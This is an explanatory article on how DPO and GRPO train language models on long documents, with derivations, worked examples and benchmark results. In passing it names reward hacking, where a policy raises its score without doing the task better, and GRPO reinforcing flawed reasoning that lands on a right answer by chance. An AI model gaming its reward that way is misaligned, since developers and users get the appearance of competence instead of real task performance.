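# How DPO and GRPO are used to train language models on long contexts, and how they fail

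## What are DPO, GRPO and long-context training data?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods for training a large language model after it has learned to predict the next word in a text. In DPO, the developer supplies two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely relative to the other. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Researchers developed both methods on short prompts, such as maths problems or requests for a summary. They now also use them to teach models to answer questions about documents of tens of thousands of words. The data for this are mostly synthetic, meaning that a program or a language model wrote the questions, the answers or the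 comparisons.

### Tokens, context windows and long inputs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of a word in English. The model produces a response one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. DPO and GRPO both work by raising the probability of some responses and lowering the probability of others.

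The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting the prompt and the response together. Long windows take a lot of computation because, in the standard design, a mechanism called attention compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

In this literature, "long" can refer to a model's input, such as a set of documents with a question at the end, or to its output, typically thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer. "Long context" means a long input. As an example of long output, NVIDIA allowed responses of up to 49,000 tokens and later 64,000 when it trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and the tasks included competition maths, where the problem itself may fit in a paragraph. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *QwenLong-L1* that with a short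 prompt the model reasons mainly from knowledge stored in its parameters, whereas with a long one it must first find the relevant information in the text and then reason from it. The distinction between input and output is a little less clear for agents, since a model that searches the web keeps adding the pages it fetches to its own input.

Suppose a user gives a model three years of a company's annual reports, about 60,000 tokens, and asks by what percentage underlying operating profit rose between 2021 and 2023. The answer depends on four passages. The company states a profit of 80 million in the 2021 report, then corrects that figure down by 5 million in a note to the 2022 report. It states a profit of 96 million in the 2023 report, but in a note many pages later it attributes 6 million of this to the sale of a warehouse, which is not underlying profit. The true rise is from 75 to 90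 million, or 20 percent. A model that misses the correction will answer 12.5 percent, and a model that misses the warehouse will answer 28 percent. A model that misses both will also answer 20 percent, because the two errors happen to cancel out.

### Rewards, policies and the two methods

The first step after the initial training is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good responses, from people or from a stronger model, and train the model to make those responses more probable. For the company reports, an SFT example would contain the documents, the question and a worked solution that uses the four passages to reach the answer, 20 percent. The model learns to imitate that solution, but nothing in the data marks 28 percent as a mistake.

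To go beyond imitation, developers need a reward, a number that expresses how good a response is. They can get it from a reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons. Or they can use a verifiable reward, which they get by checking the response against a known answer and giving 1 for "20 percent" and 0 for anything else. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions, the model being trained is called the policy. Here an action is a token, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

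A policy with no other constraint can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and penalize the policy for moving away from it. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute the divergence, developers divide the policy's probability for each of its own responses by the reference model's probability for the same response, then average the logarithms of these ratios. A response that the policy makes twice as probable as the reference model does contributes ln 2, about 0.69, and the divergence is zero if the two models agree everywhere. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting goal as the expected reward minus beta times the divergence, where the coefficient beta sets the strength of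 the penalty. DPO and GRPO are both based on that goal, although developers often leave the penalty out of GRPO, as Wan and colleagues did to let the policy explore more freely.

DPO needs preference pairs. For the company reports, the chosen response might use all four passages to reach 20 percent, while the rejected one might omit the warehouse and reach 28 percent. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both. The developer fixes the pairs beforehand, so the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training, but the pairs may not contain the mistakes it makes itself. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, DPO needs neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement-learning loop that PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an older method) requires.

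In GRPO the policy learns from fresh attempts, called rollouts. It might answer the question about the reports 16 times. If four rollouts earn a reward of 1 and twelve earn 0, the group's average is 0.25. The four successes are 0.75 above the average, so the update makes their tokens more probable. The twelve failures are 0.25 below it, so their tokens become less probable. A rollout's advantage is this difference from the average, after rescaling.

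PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the critic or value network, which learns to predict the reward. *A Brief Overview* (2026), an introduction to a related family of methods, explains that GRPO saves memory and computation by replacing that prediction with the group's average reward. The saving matters more when the prompt is long. Wan and colleagues chose group-relative methods because, they write, long inputs make a value network "computationally prohibitive". That may be slightly overstated, since a value network multiplies the computation without changing how it grows with length, and generating 16 rollouts per question also takes computation. Still, a second network that has to process 60,000 tokens for every question adds a lot of computation, and researchers seem to avoid it when they can.

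### Why the data are mostly synthetic

An annotator has to read the company reports before writing the question about them, which takes about three hours for 60,000 tokens at 250 words a minute. A second person then has to spend about as long checking that no fifth passage changes the answer. A preference pair takes more work, because the annotator has to check two responses against the documents.

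*QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), Alibaba Tongyi Lab's account of training a model for long documents, reports that beyond 32,000 tokens, human annotators struggle to write questions that need extensive reasoning and to verify the answers exhaustively. The difficulty is easy to believe, but the exact threshold deserves little weight because the team observed it in its own work and did not measure it.

The lab used language models to generate the questions. It collected 82,175 documents, about 9.2 billion tokens, including corporate annual reports, financial statements, novels, academic papers and code. From these it generated 42,700 examples and kept 14,100 after filtering. "Synthetic" therefore refers mainly to the questions and answers, since most of the documents come from the web and from public collections. The arrangement of the documents can also be artificial. The lab inserted irrelevant documents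 to reach the length it wanted, which is like mixing other companies' filings in with the three annual reports.

Besides saving labour, synthesis provides the known answers that GRPO needs for a verifiable reward. A program that composes a question from facts it has already extracted also has the answer.

The resulting inputs are long, but shorter than models' advertised context windows might suggest. Wan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 1,591 questions. With their documents, these averaged 11,437 tokens and the longest was 59,559, so the question about the company reports would have been the longest in the set. In *QwenLong-L1.5*, the average rose to 34,231 tokens and the maximum to 119,932, while the model's context window was 256,000 tokens.

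### How researchers test long-context models

Five benchmarks come up again and again in work on these methods:

- RULER tests whether a model can find planted facts, follow chains of references and count words in artificial text, at whatever length the tester chooses.
- LongBench v2 consists of multiple-choice questions that call for reasoning over long, realistic material, such as sets of documents or a code repository.
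- MRCR tests whether a model can pick out one of several nearly identical items in a long conversation, for instance the third of four poems on the same subject.
- DocMath tests numerical reasoning over long specialised documents such as financial reports, which makes it the closest of the five to the question about underlying profit.
- FRAMES consists of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

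Scores on these tests show that a model can perform poorly on a document even when it fits in the window. *GLM-5* (2026), by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports results for GLM-9B, an earlier and smaller model already fine-tuned with a 128,000-token window. The model's RULER score fell from 95 at 4,000 tokens to 75 at 128,000. On MRCR, it scored only about 37 at 64,000 tokens.

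High scores should also be interpreted carefully, because training data can closely resemble the test. The GLM-5 team added a small proportion of MRCR-like conversations to its training to strengthen recall. Wan and colleagues took 600 of their training problems from DocMath and then used DocMath as one of their seven tests. In both cases, a gain on the benchmark partly reflects practice with its format.

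### From RLHF to the methods of 2026

DPO and GRPO both developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's responses, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm, usually PPO, trains the language model, called the policy, to score well with the reward model. RLHF shaped much of how OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude respond. Liu and colleagues list its drawbacks as heavy computation, unstable training and reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published DPO, which has the same goal but trains the policy directly on people's comparisons of responses.

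The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 in DeepSeekMath, a paper on mathematical reasoning. In early 2025 it used GRPO at much larger scale to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The rewards depended largely on whether the model's final answer to a maths or programming problem was correct. Other developers quickly adopted the approach, and within months Wan and colleagues had applied it to questions about long documents, in what they describe as the first reinforcement-learning framework designed for long-context reasoning models.

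Developers still used both methods in 2026, though seldom alone. The clearest case of GRPO applied to long documents is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super*, which was trained on 21 kinds of task at once, one of them long context. Training used 16 rollouts per prompt, and generation and updating ran at the same time on separate hardware. The larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) went through a similar stage that also included long-context question answering. As the number of domains grew, each contributed only a few examples to any one batch, so NVIDIA then trained more than ten specialist models and used them as teachers for on-policy distillation. In this technique, the main model writes its own responses and the teachers supply a training signal for every token.

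DeepSeek gives distillation a still larger role in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses GRPO to train separate specialist models, then distills them into one model. This distillation replaces the mixed reinforcement-learning stage used for the previous version. DeepSeek-V4 has a context window of a million tokens, but DeepSeek's examples of specialist fields are mathematics, coding, agents and instruction following. The GLM-5 team likewise used a version of GRPO for mathematics, science, code and tool use. It had already extended the context window to 200,000 tokens through continued training on a mixture of natural and synthetic long texts. A long-context model trained with GRPO therefore may not have been trained with GRPO on long contexts.

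DPO is still used, but in a smaller role. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters adapted an open model from Alibaba for legal, tax and news work. The second DPO stage, called "Agentic, Long-Context Specialisation", uses synthetic preference pairs of up to 64,000 tokens, many of them drawn from records of a research agent's searches. The team intended DPO to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, for which it chose group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a descendant of GRPO that computes one weight per response instead of one per token. Thomson Reuters is not one of the largest developers in this field, and it used at most 368 graphics processors at any stage. The Japanese LLM-jp project also ran DPO after supervised fine-tuning, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), but as general preference training.

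All these developers publish a good deal about their recipes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less, so outsiders mostly have to guess what they use to train their strongest models on long documents.

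## What does each method optimise?

DPO and GRPO both aim to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the solution to this problem mathematically and turns it into a loss that a developer can compute from preference pairs. GRPO instead works towards the goal in small steps, one batch of rollouts at a time.

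### From the shared goal to the DPO loss

Let x be a prompt, y a response and r(x, y) the reward for that response. Let π(y|x) be the policy's probability for the response, and π_ref(y|x) the reference model's. The goal is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses, KL is the divergence between the two models, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. For any given reward, one policy is best:

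π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This policy, π_best, gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, so the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and π_best. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π and π_best are identical.

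Suppose that, when asked about underlying profit in the company reports, the reference model gives the right answer, 20 percent, with probability 0.25 and a wrong answer, 28 percent, with probability 0.75. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. If β is 1, the right answer has weight 0.25 × e, or 0.68, against 0.75 for the wrong one, so the best policy gives the right answer only 48 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, the weight of the right answer is 0.25 × e¹⁰, about 5,500, and the best policy gives it more than 99.9 percent of the time. If the reference model gives the right answer a probability of zero, the best policy never gives it, whatever the value of β.

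Nobody can compute π_best directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are already 10¹⁵ responses of three tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is therefore β times a log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. To connect this with preference data they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 equal to

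σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) occurs in both rewards and cancels, and the sum that nobody could compute is gone. The last step is to put the policy in training in the place of π_best. The log-ratio times β is now the implicit reward, the score that the policy itself gives a response by making it more or less probable than the reference model does. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

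L = −log σ( β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

This is an ordinary classification loss, and lowering it makes the recorded preferences more probable under the model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved, under mild assumptions, that any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model differs from an implicit reward only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. Such a term changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so the substitution does not restrict either.

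### A worked pair

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the policy makes the chosen response about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, a log-ratio of +2. It makes the rejected response about a twentieth as probable, a log-ratio of −3. Multiplying by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin between them is 0.5. The preference probability is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, the policy matched the reference model, so both log-ratios were 0, the preference probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

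The gradient of the loss shows what an update does with this pair:

∇L = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)]

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor in front of it, σ(−margin), is the pair's weight. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It falls to 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and rises to 0.62 at a margin of −0.5, where the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Updates therefore concentrate on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

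The loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of −4 for the good response and −9 for the bad one also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, even though the policy has made the good response about 55 times less probable than it was. This fall in probability is called likelihood displacement.

The original objective includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. Liu and colleagues describe this constraint as only implicit in DPO, through the use of the reference model. It works well when people disagree. If 62 percent of annotators prefer one response, a margin of 0.5 fits the data best, and a larger margin increases the loss. But when the answer can be checked, the correct response is preferred every time, as when one response gives the correct figure of 20 percent and the other gives 28 percent. The loss on such a pair keeps falling however far the policy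 moves. With β = 0.1, a gap of 50 between the log-ratios gives a loss of 0.007, and a gap of 100 gives an even smaller one. The derivation is correct, but it guarantees less for checkable answers than for matters of taste. For checkable answers, β mostly determines how quickly the gradient from a pair shrinks, so the developer has to limit drift by other means, such as a low learning rate or stopping early.

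### How GRPO turns scores into an update

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, a rollout's advantage is the distance of its reward from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If GRPO samples eight rollouts and gives the two correct ones a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433 (dividing by eight, not seven). Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one rollout is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training pushes down the probability of a sound first step in a wrong solution along with that of the mistake.

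The update itself works token by token. GRPO keeps a snapshot of the policy from the moment it wrote the rollouts, the old policy, and compares it with the policy as it now stands. The probability ratio ρ is the current policy's probability for a token divided by the old policy's. For each token, training maximises

the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.30 under the old policy. The objective rises as the probability grows to 0.36 and is flat beyond that, so the token gets no further push from this batch. A token in a wrong rollout likewise gets no further push once its probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.24. Taking the smaller of the two terms leaves the way back open. If the good token has dropped to 0.20 because of some other update, the clip doesn't apply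 and training can raise it again.

Clipping matters only if the developer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. On the first update, the current and old policies are the same, so their ratio ρ is 1 and there is nothing to clip. DeepSeekMath made a single update per batch, so clipping had no effect in that run.

The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts, which affects how long the policy's responses become. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), widely used training packages have since replaced this with a single average over all the tokens in the group. "GRPO" therefore refers to several slightly different formulas, and results for one may not hold for another.

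The last term is a KL penalty with its own coefficient β, which the DeepSeekMath team set to 0.04. For each token, the team estimated the penalty as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the policy gives a token 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, then q is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. If they agree, the estimate is zero. Projects that omit this term include *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for mathematics with tools. Without the term, nothing in the objective refers to the original model, so the policy can still move far from it over many small steps, even though clipping limits each step relative to the last batch.

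DeepSeekMath used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 rollouts each. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH set. When the team drew many samples per question, the correct answer was more often the majority answer after training, but it was no more likely to appear somewhere among the samples. This is roughly what one would expect, since GRPO can only strengthen a response that the policy has already produced. This one experiment with a small model from 2024 doesn't settle whether much longer training can do more.

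### Easy questions, hard questions and wasted groups

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group's scores. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) If there is a KL term, it still pulls the policy slightly back towards the reference model.

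How often a group is uniform depends on the difficulty of the question and the size of the group. A policy that succeeds on 25 percent of its attempts produces a uniform group of eight about 10 percent of the time. At a success rate of 5 percent, the figure is 66 percent. A common remedy, which comes from the GRPO variant DAPO, is to keep only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. *Reasoning Curriculum*, among others, adopted this rule. Every remaining group is useful, but the policy has already used computation on the discarded ones, each of which may have involved reading 60,000 tokens when the documents are long.

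Mixed groups don't all count equally either. With right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update simplifies a good deal. Let m be the number of correct rollouts, n the number of wrong ones and K their total. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives the gradient, ignoring clipping, as

√(mn)/K × (average direction for correct rollouts − average direction for wrong rollouts)

where the "direction" of a rollout is the change in the model's parameters that would make the rollout more probable. The factor √(mn)/K is the weight of the question, and it equals the standard deviation of the rewards. Without the division by the standard deviation, the weight would be that number squared, mn/K².

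| Correct out of eight | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout | Weight of the question | Weight without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Without division by the standard deviation, a question with one correct rollout has 44 percent of the weight of a question with four. The division raises this to 66 percent. It therefore shifts weight from questions of medium difficulty to very hard and very easy ones. People call this GRPO's standard-deviation bias, or difficulty bias.

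*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as emphasising the questions about which the policy is most uncertain. GRPO does give the most weight to questions with a success rate near one half, but it would favour them even more if it did not divide by the standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what the policy maximises. With large groups, and ignoring clipping and response length, subtracting only the mean trains the policy to maximise its success rate p, averaged over questions. Adding the division trains it to maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p instead. Raising p from 5 to 10 percent increases this quantity by 0.19, while raising it from 50 to 55 percent increases it by only 0.10. Raising p from 90 to 95 percent also adds 0.19, which is harder to justify, since few developers would say that improving on an easy question matters twice as much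 as improving on a middling one.

Giving a rare success a large advantage has some justification on hard questions, because a rare success is informative, but the success may also be accidental. For example, seven rollouts might answer 28 percent when the correct answer is 20 percent. If the eighth overlooks both the correction and the warehouse, the two errors cancel and it answers 20 percent. GRPO then gives its faulty reasoning the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

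The practical effect of the bias seems modest so far. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by response length. Each score is the percentage of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts, averaged over limits from 1 to 256 attempts. In one comparison GRPO scored 88.8 and Dr. GRPO 89.3, and on much harder problems they scored 27.7 and 28.5. The gap was wider in another comparison, at 79.2 against 83.4. Dr. GRPO scored higher each time, but because it makes two changes at once, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from no longer dividing by the standard deviation. Wu and colleagues regard the value of this scaling as an open question.

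### Data, signal, reference model and cost

*DeepSeekMath* describes each of these training methods by where the responses come from, what scores them, and how the algorithm turns a score into an update to the model. DPO and GRPO differ on all three points, though developers can change most of them.

The fixed pairs in standard DPO may come from the starting model, a stronger model or people, because the loss does not require the policy to have written them. A team can therefore reuse an expensive dataset. In GRPO, the policy or a very recent copy of it has to write the responses, because an advantage measures how a rollout compares with the policy's other attempts. Fresh rollouts therefore contain any mistake the policy picks up during training, such as confusing 2021 with 2022.

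DPO uses only the order of the two responses in a pair. Once the developer has marked one as chosen, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same effect as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. GRPO uses the scores themselves, but it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, this turns 0.51 and 0.49 into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for 0.9 and 0.1. In larger groups, the advantages depend on the relative spacing of the rewards. The middle rollout gets +0.59 when the rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1, so training reinforces it, but it gets −0.59 when they are 0, 0.1 and 1. Partial credit for finding two of the four passages can therefore help or hurt a rollout, depending on how the others in its group scored.

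DPO needs a reference model to compute its log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues used the model from supervised fine-tuning. When that model wasn't available because someone else had collected the preferences, they first trained a substitute on the chosen responses so that the reference would resemble the source of the data. GRPO uses a reference model only for its KL term, so a developer who drops that term no longer needs the model.

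To compare the computation each method needs on long inputs, suppose the company reports take up 60,000 tokens and each answer 1,000. For one DPO pair, the policy processes the documents twice, once with each answer, for a total of 122,000 tokens. The reference model does the same, but because the pairs never change, the developer can run it once in advance and store the results. For GRPO with 16 rollouts, the training pass covers 16 × 61,000 tokens, or 976,000, unless the software processes the shared documents only once. Generating the rollouts takes additional computation.

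PPO's value network, which according to *DeepSeekMath* is typically about as large as the policy, would also have to process and learn from the same 976,000 tokens. Another reason to leave it out is that it has to predict the eventual reward at every token, but the reward usually arrives only at the last one, which makes accurate predictions hard to learn. The task looks even harder with long documents. To predict halfway through an answer that it will be wrong, the value network would need to have detected the correction in the notes to the 2022 report, which is the same skill the policy is being trained to acquire. The group's average reward can be calculated without detecting that correction.

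In exchange, GRPO needs at least two responses per question and usually uses many more, while PPO can learn from one. On long documents, the extra responses add less computation than their number suggests, because all the responses in a group begin with the same 60,000 tokens, and a good generation program can process those tokens once for the whole group.

### How alike the two gradients are

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* states as a theorem that, with binary rewards and no clipping, DPO and GRPO push along the same pairwise directions and differ only in the positive weights they attach to them. The GRPO gradient contains the average direction for correct rollouts minus the average direction for wrong ones. This equals the average difference over all pairs of one correct and one wrong rollout. Two correct rollouts out of eight, for example, give twelve such pairs. Each pair contributes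 the same kind of term as in the DPO gradient, which makes one response more likely and the other less likely.

Wu and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. They define a contrastive loss as one whose gradient raises the probability of positive examples and lowers that of negative ones, and prove that the DPO and GRPO objectives both qualify. This doesn't tell us much, because the definition allows any weights on the examples. Read literally, it would include supervised fine-tuning, which gives negative examples a weight of zero.

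DPO and GRPO weight their pairs differently. DPO gives each pair its own weight, which depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. This weight was 0.38 × β in the worked example. It shrinks as the margin grows but never quite reaches zero, even if the policy has long since stopped writing anything like the rejected response, so a fixed pair keeps contributing to the updates for as long as the developer trains on it. GRPO sets one weight per question, which all twelve pairs share. This weight falls to zero once the policy gets the question right every time, so GRPO stops updating the policy when it reliably answers all the training questions correctly.

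Since DPO needs only two responses per prompt, Wu and colleagues reasoned from the resemblance that GRPO might also work with two. With two rollouts, the advantages are +1 and −1 if one is right and the other wrong, and zero otherwise. The team trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems and compared groups of two with groups of 16. Groups of two reached 98.1 percent of the average performance of groups of 16, with 12.5 percent of the rollouts and 21 percent of the training time. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the MATH set, training took 2.4 hours with groups of two and 9.3 hours with groups of 16. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems was 75.2 percent and 75.9 percent, respectively.

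The average hides differences between models. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved 46.8 percent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with pairs, and 56.4 percent after training with groups of 16. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, pairs did better by 4.6 points. Wu and colleagues argue that small groups don't explore hard questions any less than large ones if the total number of rollouts is the same. That argument doesn't cover their main experiment, where the small groups had an eighth of the rollouts, although needing fewer rollouts is the attraction of small groups.

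Averaged over many pairs, a rollout's advantage in a group of two is its reward minus the success rate, with no division by the standard deviation. The near-equal scores are therefore a second, indirect sign that the division doesn't matter much, at least on maths.

Pairs would probably save less compute on long documents than on short problems. At a success rate of 25 percent, two rollouts both succeed or both fail 62.5 percent of the time and so provide no training signal, compared with about 1 percent of the time for groups of 16. A wasted pair uses little compute on a fifty-word maths problem. On the company reports, the model would process 60,000 tokens and in most cases get no training signal, so it is probably better to generate more rollouts while the documents are in memory.

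### Offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO compared

If the gradients are so similar, the source of the responses may matter more than the formula. An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* hints at this. The team fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on correct solutions, generated either by the starting model or by the current model during training. The two versions did about equally well at first, while the current model still resembled the starting one, but the version trained on the current model's solutions later did clearly better.

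Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the more direct test in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with DPO and GRPO and varied how often the program that generates responses received the latest version of the policy. In offline DPO, the starting model generated every pair of responses. In online DPO, the program received the latest policy after every update, and in semi-online DPO after every 5, 10 or 100 updates. GRPO was always online.

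The team used maths problems and ordinary user requests as tasks. For the maths problems, a program checked the final answer, and each DPO pair consisted of one random correct response and one random wrong one. User requests have no reference answer, so a reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed the pair. The table gives percentage accuracy on the three maths tests. It also gives scores from GPT-4-1106 on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model, and from GPT-4o on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding requests.

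| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Moving DPO from offline to online raised its Math500 score by five points, while online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. The gap between offline and online was far larger on user requests. Lanchantin and colleagues say that online DPO did slightly better than GRPO there, but it is hard to say which method is better, because online DPO led by eight points on AlpacaEval and trailed by four on Arena-Hard.

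Lanchantin and colleagues also tested two variants of the DPO loss. The first, a "group" version, pairs every correct response with every wrong one, which makes it very similar to GRPO. The second adds the DPO and GRPO losses together. Both performed about as well as DPO with a single random pair. When the responses are fresh, the exact weighting of the pairs seems to matter little, at least for maths at this scale.

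The experiment compared two tuned recipes that differed in more than their losses, which limits how far the result generalises. On maths, β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO, and the team refreshed the reference model during online DPO but not during GRPO. The team's GRPO also didn't divide by the standard deviation or the response length. It made only one update per batch, because the proof that justifies the probability ratio in PPO doesn't apply to an advantage that covers a whole response. A developer who uses the original GRPO formula might get somewhat different results.

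Responses also don't have to come from the latest version of the policy. On maths, semi-online DPO with 100 updates between refreshes scored 58.9 on Math500, and no method in the table scored higher. On user requests, an interval of 100 was too unstable, so Lanchantin and colleagues used intervals of 5 and 10. Between refreshes, many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the policy to update, which should be especially useful when each prompt includes a long document. But the team used short prompts and capped the length at 2,048 tokens or less, so they didn't measure how much time this saves on long documents or how much fixed pairs hurt performance at 60,000 tokens.

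## How is DPO used to train models on long documents?

Before DPO can start, a person or a model has to judge which of two answers about a long text is better. People are slow at this, and language models do it badly if they simply read everything and choose. In *LongReward*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested this on 464 pairs of answers that they had ranked by hand. They gave GLM-4, a large model from Zhipu AI, the document, the question and both answers. Its choice matched the human one 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A reward model that was given the question and the answers but not the document did about as well, at 58.3 percent.

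Researchers therefore try to avoid asking for a single judgment of the whole text. Some split the judging into small steps. Others construct the pair so that they know in advance which answer is better, usually by giving the model better evidence for one answer than for the other.

### Scoring answers in small steps

In LongReward, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, logic, faithfulness and completeness, and the average of the four scores is the reward. For helpfulness and logic, the judge needs only the question and the answer. For faithfulness, it breaks the answer into statements, and a search program fetches the five 128-token passages that best match each one. A statement gets one point if the passages support it, half a point if they partly support it and zero otherwise. For completeness, the judge goes through the document in blocks of 4,096 tokens, extracts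 anything relevant to the question, and compares the answer with these extracts.

In the company reports example, an answer of 28 percent can pass the faithfulness check because the 2023 report does state a profit of 96 million. The completeness check should catch the error when the judge reaches the block with the warehouse note. The combined score agreed with the human rankings 66.2 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 57.8 percent when Zhang and colleagues left out either faithfulness or completeness, the two scores that depend on the document.

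To make a preference pair, the team sampled ten answers to a question from the model in training and took the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. These two should be easier to rank than a random pair, so the labels are probably more than 66 percent accurate. On long-document questions and summaries graded by GPT-4o, DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 55.0 after supervised fine-tuning to 59.9, and GLM-4-9B's from 56.6 to 62.1. A method that needs much less compute, using a larger model's answer as chosen and the model's own as rejected, reached 56.2 with Llama and 60.5 with GLM.

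The effect on accuracy is less clear. The documents supported 91.9 percent of the facts in Llama's answers before DPO and 92.9 percent after it. But the answers also became longer and contained about 50 percent more facts, so the average number of unsupported facts per answer rose from about 1.8 to 2.3. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every example requires tens of calls to the judge.

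### Pairs from better and worse evidence

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LOGO*, selected chosen and rejected responses without a judge. They cut each document into chunks of 512 tokens and used a program to score each chunk by the number of names, dates and other entities it shared with the question. The chosen response was the model's answer from the high-scoring chunks. Each chosen response had two rejected ones, which the model generated from irrelevant chunks or from a mixture of relevant and irrelevant ones. For training, all three responses were paired with the same longer context.

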